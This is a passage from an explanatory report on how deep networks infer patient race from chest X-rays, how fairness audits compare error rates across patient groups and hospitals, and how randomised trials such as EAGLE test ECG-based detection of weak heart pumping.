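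The networks could also tell race without most of the factors that might have explained their performance. When patients were grouped by body-mass index, the AUCs within each group were between 0.92 and 0.99. On chest X-rays labelled as having no abnormal finding, the AUCs were 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for white patients, about the same as on the full collection.

Models might tell race from bone density, because Black patients have denser bones on average and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, which turned the brightest areas a uniform grey, and trained new networks on the altered images. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. This doesn't fully rule out bone, because capping the brightness can leave the outline of a rib visible, and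 the researchers acknowledged that they could not check how much bone remained.

Banerjee and colleagues also considered whether the networks could detect race through poorer health caused by years of discrimination. If so, they reasoned, the networks should do better on older patients, in whom the damage would have built up. But the AUC for Black patients did not rise steadily with age. It was 0.95 for patients under 20, 0.91 between 20 and 40, 0.94 between 40 and 60, 0.95 between 60 and 80, and 0.93 over 80. This is some evidence that the networks don't rely on damage that accumulates with age, but it isn't evidence against effects that begin in childhood.

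### Filtering out coarse or fine detail

A different set of experiments asked whether the clue was a large shape, such as the outline of the chest, or a fine texture. To separate the two, the team used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad waves make up the large areas of light and dark, and narrow waves make up edges and texture. For a square picture with *N* pixels on each side, the strength of each wave is

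F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of a pixel, the sum runs over all the pixels, and the wave repeats *u* times across the picture and *v* times down it. Plotted on a grid, the broad waves lie near the centre and the narrow ones further out.

A low-pass filter keeps the waves inside a circle around the centre and sets the rest to zero, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter does the opposite, leaving only fine detail. The program then turns the remaining waves back into a picture. With a circle 10 units across, the low-pass filter keeps only waves that repeat five times or fewer across the image. With a circle 100 units across, the high-pass filter removes waves that repeat 50 times or fewer. On a picture 40 cm wide, that high-pass filter would leave only patterns in which each pair of light and dark stripes is less than 8 mm across.

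The researchers trained and tested networks on filtered MIMIC-CXR images. With the low-pass filter, accuracy stayed high until the circle was about 10 units across, when the images were badly blurred. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high until the circle was about 100 units across. By then the images had no recognisable anatomy, and the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were X-rays.

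Either the coarse or the fine detail is therefore enough for a model to tell race. Banerjee and colleagues also kept only the waves between two circles, removing all coarser and finer detail. The AUC for telling white patients from the others was 0.86 with fairly coarse waves (10 to 25 units), 0.87 with a middle range (50 to 75) and 0.75 with very fine waves (125 to 150). When they instead removed everything between 10 and 150 units, the AUC was 0.82.

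The high-pass result doesn't show that the networks had found a fine feature of the body, because electronic noise from the detector and software sharpening also affect the fine detail in an X-ray. A network could identify race from an unrecognisable picture because the picture still contained traces of the patient, the equipment or both.

### Cropping, shrinking and adding noise

The team divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid to find out where the information lies. Networks trained with any one square blacked out had AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for white patients. The information therefore can't come only from one corner, for example from the letter that technicians place on the image to mark left or right.

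Gichoya and colleagues then trained networks on one square at a time, each a ninth of the image. According to the preprint, the AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row and 0.81 or 0.82 for those in the middle row. In the bottom row it was 0.75 at the sides and 0.60 in the centre. They wrote that one square was usually almost as good as the whole image, which is fair for the top row but not for the bottom.

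Networks trained on whole X-rays identified race better from everything except the lungs (0.85 to 0.87) than from the lungs alone (0.68 to 0.74). The team's radiologists searched heat maps for a region that the networks consistently used and found none.

Shrinking the images reduced accuracy gradually. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, about 0.79 at 32 by 32 and between 0.63 and 0.66 at four by four. A four-by-four image has only 16 grey squares, which can convey little more than the rough shape of the body and the overall exposure. The networks still did about as well with these images as the statistical models did with age, sex, disease and build.

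Adding random noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Networks did better on low-pass-filtered images, which are also blurred, probably because the team trained new networks on those images but tested the noise and blur on networks that had seen only clean ones. Part of the drop would then come from unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

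### The limits of elimination

The combined test is the best evidence that ordinary medical facts don't explain the result. At Emory, age, sex, disease and build together gave an AUC of 0.65, while a network given the X-ray reached 0.99 for Black patients. Under the bell-curve formula used for the eye photographs, these AUCs correspond to separations of 0.545 and 3.29 standard deviations. Matching the X-ray network would take about 36 independent sets of facts, (3.29 / 0.545)², each as informative as age, sex, disease and build combined.

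But the records contain less detail than the images. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are. A disease label shows that a patient has an enlarged heart but not how large it is. The statistical models therefore tested build and disease only as the records describe them. The National Cancer Institute summary mentions disease severity and general health as explanations that remain possible.

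Removing clues one at a time can also make a clue look unimportant even if a network given the full image uses it. Suppose that rib shape and soft-tissue brightness each identify race fairly well. If researchers hide the ribs, a newly trained network relies on the brightness, and if they even out the brightness, it relies on the ribs. Networks could identify race from images altered by either filter, and from many single squares, which shows that X-rays do repeat the information in this way.

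A network may use bone when it is visible and still do well without it, so the brightness experiment is compatible with the pictures that Lang and colleagues generated, in which more conspicuous bones raised the score for Black race. Eliminating candidate causes also can't rule out one that nobody thought to test. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and say only that they could not identify any specific feature.

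### Two lower results

One experiment in the study doesn't fit the general pattern. The researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group, and its AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.75, compared with their usual 0.94 on this collection. If the network's scores for Black patients and for other patients each follow a bell curve, the two curves are less than half as far apart at 0.75 as at 0.94. The published paper includes the 0.75 result in its list of experiments but doesn't mention it in the discussion.

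Taken alone, the AUC of 0.75 after balancing diseases across groups suggests that disease accounts for much of the signal. The result for X-rays with no abnormal finding suggests the opposite. The network trained on 35,307 of these images, according to the preprint, and its AUC was about 0.94. A smaller training set may explain the lower AUC, since balancing diseases usually means discarding many images. To test this, researchers could train another network on a random selection of the same size, as Gerrits and colleagues did in Qatar. Without that comparison, the 0.75 is a reason to think disease may play some part, but it doesn't show how large a part.

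The other low figure comes from an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues. According to Gichoya and colleagues, that team measured how well networks could learn race from 1,296 chest X-rays at one institution and obtained an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Every chest X-ray result in the main table is above that interval. Jabbour's group had trained the networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only the final layers on their own data. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that mismatched labels between the collections might have lowered the score, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the images.

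The two studies may have measured different things. If all of a network's layers can be adjusted, it can learn to detect any sign of race in the image. If only the last layers can change, it must rely on features learned for an earlier purpose, which may retain little information about race. Gichoya and colleagues mention another network of that kind, trained to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, which could not identify patients' race.

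In a similar test, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its intermediate numbers. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen did the same in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) with another disease network trained on MIMIC-CXR, and got an AUC of only 0.64. Their test covered four groups, including Hispanic patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They also used only frontal views and one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the training images, steps they expected to limit what the network learned about race.

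Such a test can succeed even if the network learned nothing about race from its disease training. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker's group, which found about as much information about race in disease networks as in a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. General-purpose filters for edges and brightness preserve some of this information.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

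A network can also predict a label better than chance when the patient's body holds no information about it. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed this with deliberately absurd tasks, training networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

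Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes networks that predicted from knee X-rays whether people drink beer, which a knee is not thought to show. It reports that the networks relied on features such as differences in equipment and the markers that clinics put on their images. Networks can identify with more than 95% accuracy which of the project's clinics took an X-ray.

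A network could come close to the published AUC for beer by recognising only the clinic, without learning anything about any individual's habits. Suppose two clinics each send 100 patients, of whom 20 avoid beer at the first and 60 at the second. If the network gives everyone from the second clinic a higher score, it ranks the avoider higher in half of all avoider-drinker pairs. In another 42%, both patients come from the same clinic and tie. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.71.

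Medical models built for diagnosis also use shortcuts of this kind. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists networks that detected collapsed lungs from the chest drains doctors had inserted to treat them. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that predicted pneumonia by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Brandon Hill, a machine learning scientist at Dartmouth, and his team tried to remove the shortcuts by altering the images in advance, with little success. Hill said that when the researchers blocked one clue, the network would learn another it had previously ignored, and that it could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The same difficulty limits the elimination experiments on race. The networks also produced heat maps, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls these spurious, so they were no safeguard either.

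The race results are harder to dismiss than the beer results because they are much more accurate and hold in hospitals that supplied no training data. A network that had only learned to recognise clinics in Boston would have no basis for predicting race in Atlanta. But testing at other hospitals does not rule out a shortcut that the hospitals share. If staff in all three cities more often X-ray patients of one race in bed, or with a particular kind of machine, a network that detects the method will predict race in all three.

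### How the picture was taken

A rival explanation is that part of the signal comes from the way hospitals take and process X-rays. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, with the beam passing from back to front. Those too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Exposure, distance to the machine and processing software also vary. If any of these differ between racial groups, because of illness, insurance or which hospital people go to, a model can use them as clues to race.

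The main study of the idea is a 2024 article by Lotter in *Nature Communications*, whose title states that acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen, it found that technical factors such as the view position contribute substantially. They also cite Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from a histogram of each X-ray, a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. A histogram contains no shapes, but it changes with bone density and the amount of soft tissue as well as with exposure and processing, so the result doesn't show whether the signal comes from equipment or anatomy.

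Lang and colleagues found a similar technical influence on a different output, a network's score for abnormality. Underexposure raised the score in their generated chest X-rays, although it is a fault in the image and not a disease. A network can evidently learn to respond to exposure while being trained on a medical task.

Gichoya and colleagues had considered differences in equipment and thought they didn't fully explain the result. Networks trained on X-rays from a single type of machine or a single hospital location still predicted race well, which rules out differences between machines as the sole cause. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, all patients had also gone to the same places for their X-rays, and the researchers presumed that the procedure was the same regardless of race. This second argument is weaker, because patients in the same building may be standing or lying down, and staff adjust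 the settings for each person.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to name the clues. The researchers first trained a network to sort chest X-rays into Asian, Black and white patients. It was about 75% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. They then had a second AI system describe how the images the network had confidently classified as white differed from those it had confidently classified as Asian. This system writes captions for a few images from each set, uses a language model to propose differences, and checks each proposal against all the images.

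The differences it listed for white patients included breathing tubes in a particular position and more implanted ports for giving drugs. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues concluded that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race.

Their evidence is too weak to support "largely". On test sets with known answers, the system's first choice was right 47% of the time, and 23% on the hardest ones. It describes images in the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it is likely to detect a tube but unlikely to detect a slight difference in contrast. The researchers didn't remove the ports and tubes to see whether the network's accuracy fell. They also left Black patients out of this comparison. The 14 disease labels in the earlier study included one for medical devices, yet all the labels together predicted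 race with an AUC of at most 0.61.

Sutariya and Petersen altered the images to reduce what disease networks learn about race, not to explain how they learn it. Cropping each image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on Stanford patients and barely changed the accuracy of diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for disease from 0.74 to 0.70. On patients from the training hospital, neither step made much difference. Some of the information about race that the networks could still use at Stanford therefore lay outside the lungs, where an X-ray shows the shoulders, arms, markers and edges of the exposed area.

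The work published in 2026 suggests that differences in how X-rays are taken and in patients' care partly explain how models tell race. It doesn't show that these differences explain most of it, and the generated images suggest that bone contributes too. Gichoya and colleagues had concluded that race information would be extremely hard to isolate, and that human oversight could do little to catch its misuse. If much of that information comes from technique, hospitals could remove some of it by standardising how they take and process X-rays, but this would have little effect on a signal that comes from the body.

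Researchers could estimate the two shares with existing images. MIMIC-CXR has more than four X-rays per patient on average, and some patients will have had one taken standing and another in bed within a few days. A patient's reported race and bone density don't change in that time, so a consistent shift in the network's score for race between the two X-rays would have to come from the technique or from a change in the patient's condition. Comparing X-rays from patients whose condition stayed the same would help separate these two causes. Gichoya and colleagues also suggested examining the signals that a machine records before its software turns them into a picture.

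## Comparisons of errors across patient groups and hospitals

A network that diagnoses disease from an X-ray and can also recognise race might make more mistakes for one racial group, and the radiologist using it would have no way of noticing. Gichoya and colleagues did not test for this, and they state that their study established no new racial disparity in accuracy. They relied on earlier research for evidence that such disparities exist. They nevertheless wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments do not show this, because a network's intermediate numbers can contain information about race that has no effect on its diagnosis.

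An audit compares a network's error rates between groups of patients. Auditors need the network's outputs, the correct diagnoses and a record of each patient's group, but they do not need to know what the network has detected.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) audited networks trained on 707,626 X-rays of 129,819 patients from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The networks could output "no finding", meaning that an X-ray showed none of the listed diseases. The team measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients who wrongly received this output. These patients would wait longer if a hospital used such a network to decide whose X-ray a doctor should read first.

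In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. The networks were also less likely to class healthy people in these groups as ill. They therefore leaned towards classing patients in these groups as healthy, rather than making both kinds of error more often.

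The pattern was different in the NIH collection, where the networks most often missed disease in men and in people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and few of the patients in the test were over 80.

A doctor who sees a "no finding" output wants to know how likely it is that the patient is actually ill. This probability tended to be lower for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones. A smaller share of the younger people were ill, so a "no finding" output was more often correct for them, even though the networks missed a larger share of the ill patients among them.

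Newer models also have large gaps between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

### One threshold for two groups

An audit that compares only AUCs can miss such differences. Suppose a model scores eight patients in each of two groups and flags everyone above 0.55:

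| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of ill patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ill patients missed | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The scores in group B are all 0.2 lower, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In both groups, the ill patient has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs. But the model misses twice as many ill patients in group B.

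*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a network that detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert, Stanford's collection of chest X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.86 for both white and Black patients. With the same threshold for all patients, it missed 23% of effusions in white patients and 29% in Black patients. It also gave fewer false alarms for Black patients, 16% compared with 21% for white patients.

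A network that recognises race could produce this shift by learning how common a disease is in each group. In CheXpert, 41% of white patients' X-rays and 33% of Black patients' are labelled as showing effusion. Suppose two X-rays show identical signs of fluid, and the network gives the white patient a probability of 0.50. Adjusting for the lower rate among Black patients would multiply the odds by (0.33/0.67) / (0.41/0.59), or 0.71, and give the Black patient a probability of 0.41. The network's probabilities could be accurate on average in both groups, yet it would miss more of the Black patients who were ill. The Stanford figures don't show that the network worked this way.

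In the example with eight patients, lowering group B's threshold to 0.35 would make both error rates equal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that this requires knowing each patient's group, and that how people describe their own race can vary with age and circumstances. Setting a threshold for every combination of two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups would also require 60 thresholds, and some of those groups would have too few patients to set one reliably.

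### How different disease rates can look like bias

A network can miss disease more often in one racial group than in another even if it misses each disease at the same rate in both. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion, which suggests that lesions are harder to detect. Suppose a network misses 10% of effusions and 30% of lesions, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of the ill patients in one group have an effusion and 20% have a lesion, the network misses 14% of them. If the ill patients in another group are split evenly between the two conditions, it misses 20%.

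In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of white patients' X-rays show an effusion, compared with 16% of Black patients'. The groups also differ in age. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that such differences would contribute to the reported gaps.

Glocker and colleagues used a method called resampling to separate these explanations:

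1. Choose one threshold for all patients and count the errors in each racial group.
2. Draw X-rays at random from the test set to make a new one, returning each to the pool so that it can come up again.
3. Weight the draw so that the racial groups are equal in size and have similar ages and disease rates.
4. Count the errors again. If a gap disappears, differences in age or disease probably caused it. If it remains, it needs another explanation.

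| Error | Collection | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patient classed as "no finding" | CheXpert | 20%, 20% | 23%, 20% |
| Ill patient classed as "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19%, 20% | 25%, 21% |
| Effusion missed | CheXpert | 23%, 22% | 29%, 28% |
| Effusion missed | MIMIC-CXR | 16%, 15% | 21%, 20% |

Resampling removed most of the gap in "no finding" errors but none of the gap in missed effusions. So the original audit measured a real difference in error rates, but much of the difference by race probably came from who the patients were and what diseases they had.

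The remedy for a gap in error rates depends on its cause, though the cause makes no difference to a patient whose disease the network misses. Developers can adjust for differences in age and disease by reweighting the training data or changing thresholds. If the labels are wrong, someone has to reread the X-rays.

Some of the labels in these collections may well be wrong, because programs extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist missed a disease, the label is wrong too. Suppose that 100 Black patients have a disease and radiologists recorded it in only 80. A network that repeats the radiologists' mistakes matches every label and looks perfect, while a network that detects all 100 appears to raise 20 false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that an audit with biased labels can make an unfair model look fair, or the reverse. However, the accurate network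 in this example would seem to class too many Black patients as ill, whereas the networks in the 2021 audit classed too few as ill. This kind of labelling error therefore can't explain the reported gap, and it could mean that the true gap is larger.

### Whether a network uses race

The gap in missed effusions might arise because the network uses race. Training a new last layer to predict race can't show whether it does, because the new layer can predict race even when the rest of the network learned nothing about it. Glocker and colleagues measured this for identifying Black patients in CheXpert. The AUC was 0.78 with a network trained to detect disease in all patients, 0.79 with one trained only on white patients, 0.78 with one trained on everyday photographs and 0.67 with one with random weights.

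They compared this to a program that sorts objects by colour, which might compute features that also reveal an object's shape but give shape no weight in its answer. To find out if the network used race, they checked whether the differences between ill and healthy patients in its intermediate numbers lined up with the differences between racial groups. They saw no obvious overlap, though the scores for effusion were shifted for Black patients. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their method could miss a weak dependence.

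In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. They found that the more information a network's intermediate numbers contained about a demographic characteristic, the more its error rates tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in "no finding" errors, 0.71 for race in missed effusions and 0.59 for sex in missed collapsed lungs. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations are suggestive, but a change in training could affect both the information a network retains and its error rates without one causing the other.

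### Corrections that do not carry over to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues also tested ways to even out error rates. One method gives extra weight during training to the group with the worst results. Another trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's intermediate values, and penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. Without correction, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods closed this gap on other patients from the same Boston hospital while keeping a similar AUC.

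The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with higher AUCs in Boston generally had higher AUCs elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston were less reliably fairer elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three others, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to those elsewhere.

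One network, trained at Stanford, underdiagnosed women and men there at almost equal rates, with the rate for women 0.1 percentage points higher. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. A hospital that relied on the Stanford audit when buying the network would not have expected the wider gap.

On average, the networks that retained the least information about patients' groups had smaller gaps elsewhere than the networks chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. This is a practical reason to measure how much of that information a network retains.

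The corrections had drawbacks. For "no finding", networks with more equal error rates across groups tended to give less equally reliable probabilities. When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable probabilities.

### Audits of heart and eye models

ECG networks can also infer demographic traits. *Electrocardiographic sex index* reports an AUC of 0.95 for predicting sex. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes networks that distinguish the ECGs of healthy Black and white people, apparently from differences that are largely non-genetic.

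In audits of models that detect weak heart pumping, some error rates differed more by age than by sex. The network in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) detected 81.4% of cases in men and 81.0% in women at hospitals that had supplied no training data. But it gave false alarms for 27.7% of people over 75, compared with 10.7% of those under 60. Heart conditions that become more common with age may explain part of this difference. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports a specificity of 78.3% overall, 70.7% in people over 70, and only 28.2% in people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction.

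Small groups can make an audit look more reassuring than it is. The 2026 network had a sensitivity of 100% among patients of "other or multiple race", but only about five of those 70 patients had weak pumping. If there were five, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 48%, even though the network detected them all.

Evidence on race is fairly encouraging for ECG models. The review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes a test on almost 100,000 patients in which a model for detecting weak pumping had a high AUC in all five racial and ethnic groups. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, reported that accuracy held up when the training data were demographically unbalanced, though four of them work for a company, Carelog. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced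 electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* found no difference between ethnic groups in the United States for a model trained on East Asian patients. But a model with a high AUC in every group could still miss disease more often in some groups than in others when the same threshold is used for all. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* also mentions a model for predicting heart failure that was less accurate for young Black women.

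Even when a model has the same error rates in every patient group, a positive result is more likely to be correct in groups where the disease is more common. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* audited three models for transthyretin amyloid disease in 3,416 people with heart failure. The disease was present in 19% of Black patients and 3% to 5% of other groups, and all three models met the audit's standard for missed cases among Black patients. If a model had a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in every group, about half of the Black patients it flagged would have the disease, compared with one in seven of those flagged in a group where 4% had it.

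*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study of fairness corrections, used 6,800 photographs to test networks that detect retinal disease. The rate of missed disease differed by 43 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between men and women.

The ages of the people in the training data may contribute to such gaps. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares a network trained mostly on people under 70 with one trained on Moorfields patients, more than half of whom were over 70. For detecting diabetic eye disease, the first network's AUC was 0.073 higher than the second's among people under 40 and 0.047 lower among those over 70. The two datasets may also differ in other ways, but a general difference in quality would not explain why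 the first network did better among younger people and the second among older people.

### A model that narrowed a racial gap

A model can also correct a bias in the existing way of reading an image. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a 2021 study in which Pierson and colleagues built a model to reduce a health disparity. Black patients with arthritis report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same standard severity grade. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, some people had wondered whether stress or other factors outside the knee made the pain worse.

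Pierson's team trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* gives the sample sizes as 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation. The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with equally severe arthritis. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%. If Black patients reported pain 10 points worse on average, the gap would shrink to 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and to 5.7 among those with the same network score.

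The choice of label made this possible, because a network trained to copy the standard grades would have learned to ignore whatever the grades leave out. The network also did better when its training data included patients from minority groups, even when the total number of patients stayed the same. Severity grades influence who is offered a knee replacement, so a better measure could change who gets treatment.

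According to Gichoya and colleagues, this knee network could not identify patients' race. A network that recognised race could have achieved the same result by predicting more pain for Black patients, without finding anything in the knee. The study's X-rays came from the same project as those in the beer and beans experiments, so comparing patients within each clinic would help rule out a shortcut based on the clinic.

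### Patients whose group nobody recorded

Audits can detect unequal errors even if nobody knows whether a network relies on bone, exposure or something else, but they can't compare groups that the records don't identify. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could compare racial groups in only one of their three collections. In that one, about 100,000 X-rays had no record of race or insurance because the hospital had collected those details only from patients admitted to intensive care. Only two of Yang and colleagues' six collections recorded race, one from Boston and one from Stanford. Their evidence from Spain and Vietnam therefore concerns age and sex and can't show whether racial fairness carries over to those countries.

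An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose a model misses 15% of cases in most patients but 40% in a group that makes up a tenth of those who are ill. The overall rate is 17.5%, which a hospital might attribute to chance or slightly harder cases. Audits also leave out people whose diagnosis nobody checked. If doctors order fewer echocardiograms for one group, the audit will count fewer of the cases of weak heart pumping that the model missed in that group.

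Gichoya and colleagues recommended that image collections include self-reported race where possible. Without it, a network could still infer race from the images, but researchers could not compare the network's errors between racial groups.

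## Randomised trials of acting on a finding no one can see

A randomised trial can show what doctors do with a model's outputs and whether their patients end up healthier, which an audit of the model's errors can't. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors will see the output, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average, and then compare what happens to the patients in each group. No one has to judge individual flags by looking at the ECG. If the model is often wrong, or if doctors ignore it, the two groups will have similar outcomes.

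Some trials also run the model on the control group's ECGs but withhold the results from doctors. Researchers can then compare flagged patients whose doctors received a warning with flagged patients whose doctors did not.

### The EAGLE trial

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which tested a Mayo Clinic model in ordinary practice. The model detects weak pumping of the heart. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin either to see the model's output or to work as usual. Over eight months, 22,641 adults with no known heart failure had an ECG. The researchers counted how many were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, defined as 50% or less, within 90 days.

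They randomised teams rather than patients, presumably because a doctor who receives alerts about some patients may start looking harder at others. This has a statistical cost. A team tends to treat its patients alike, so 100 patients from one team provide less information than 100 patients from 100 teams. Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the average number of patients in a cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how much more alike they are than patients from different clusters. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, used an ICC of 0.0017 and treated the 45 sites as clusters, with 503 patients each. The design effect was 1.85, which made the 22,641 patients worth about 12,200 independent ones. With the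 120 teams as clusters, the same formula gives about 17,200, so their correction was probably stricter than it needed to be.

When the model flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received follow-up emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining.

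| | Usual care | Clinicians saw the output |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The odds of a new diagnosis were 32% higher with the model, though the confidence interval, 1% to 61%, only just excludes no effect. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports five extra diagnoses per 1,000 people screened. The model flagged 6% of patients, and there were five extra diagnoses per 100 flagged patients, which accounts for about three of the five per 1,000 screened. The other two were apparently among people the model had not flagged, and could be due to chance or differences between the teams.

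Even with the reminders, half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram. Doctors would have scanned 38 in 100 anyway, so the alert changed the decision for only 11 or 12 in 100. Those additional scans seem to have been worth doing, because if every diagnosis came from a scan, more than four in ten of them found a weak heart, about the same rate as for scans ordered without an alert. Ahmed and colleagues give the positive predictive value in EAGLE as about 19.5%, but that figure counts flagged patients who had no scan as if they were healthy. Among those who had a scan, it was closer to 39%.

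Clinicians differed widely in how often they followed the model's advice. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that those who followed it most were twice as likely to diagnose low ejection fraction as those who followed it least. The high adopters also tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, according to CLP Magazine, while age, sex and years in practice made no significant difference. This comparison was not randomised, because the clinicians chose how to respond. Doctors who ordered more scans may have had patients who needed them more.

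### Why more diagnoses are not yet better health

EAGLE showed that doctors find more weak hearts when a model flags patients who may have one. Patients benefit only if the diagnosis leads to treatment and the treatment helps people diagnosed this way. Weak pumping is treatable, so a benefit is plausible. But a person with an ejection fraction of 48% has less to gain than one at 25%, and EAGLE counted both as cases. Some of the people diagnosed might never have become ill, and the diagnosis could bring them only worry and unnecessary drugs.

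A trial of this size could not have detected a realistic effect on deaths. Five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients is about 58 among the 11,573 patients whose clinicians saw the output. If treatment saved one in 20 of those 58, there would be about three fewer deaths, far too few to distinguish from chance. Bollmann and colleagues note that EAGLE was not designed to show that patients benefit.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with modelling. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combined the trial's results with a Markov model, which simulates patients over the rest of their lives, using set probabilities of moving from one state of health to another. Any lifetime benefit estimated this way depends on the assumed probabilities, because nobody has followed the real patients for that long.

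### A trial that counted deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, measured survival directly in a trial in Taiwan. They tested a model that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying from any cause. When a model flags weak pumping of the heart, the doctor knows which scan to order, but no scan can confirm a high risk of death.

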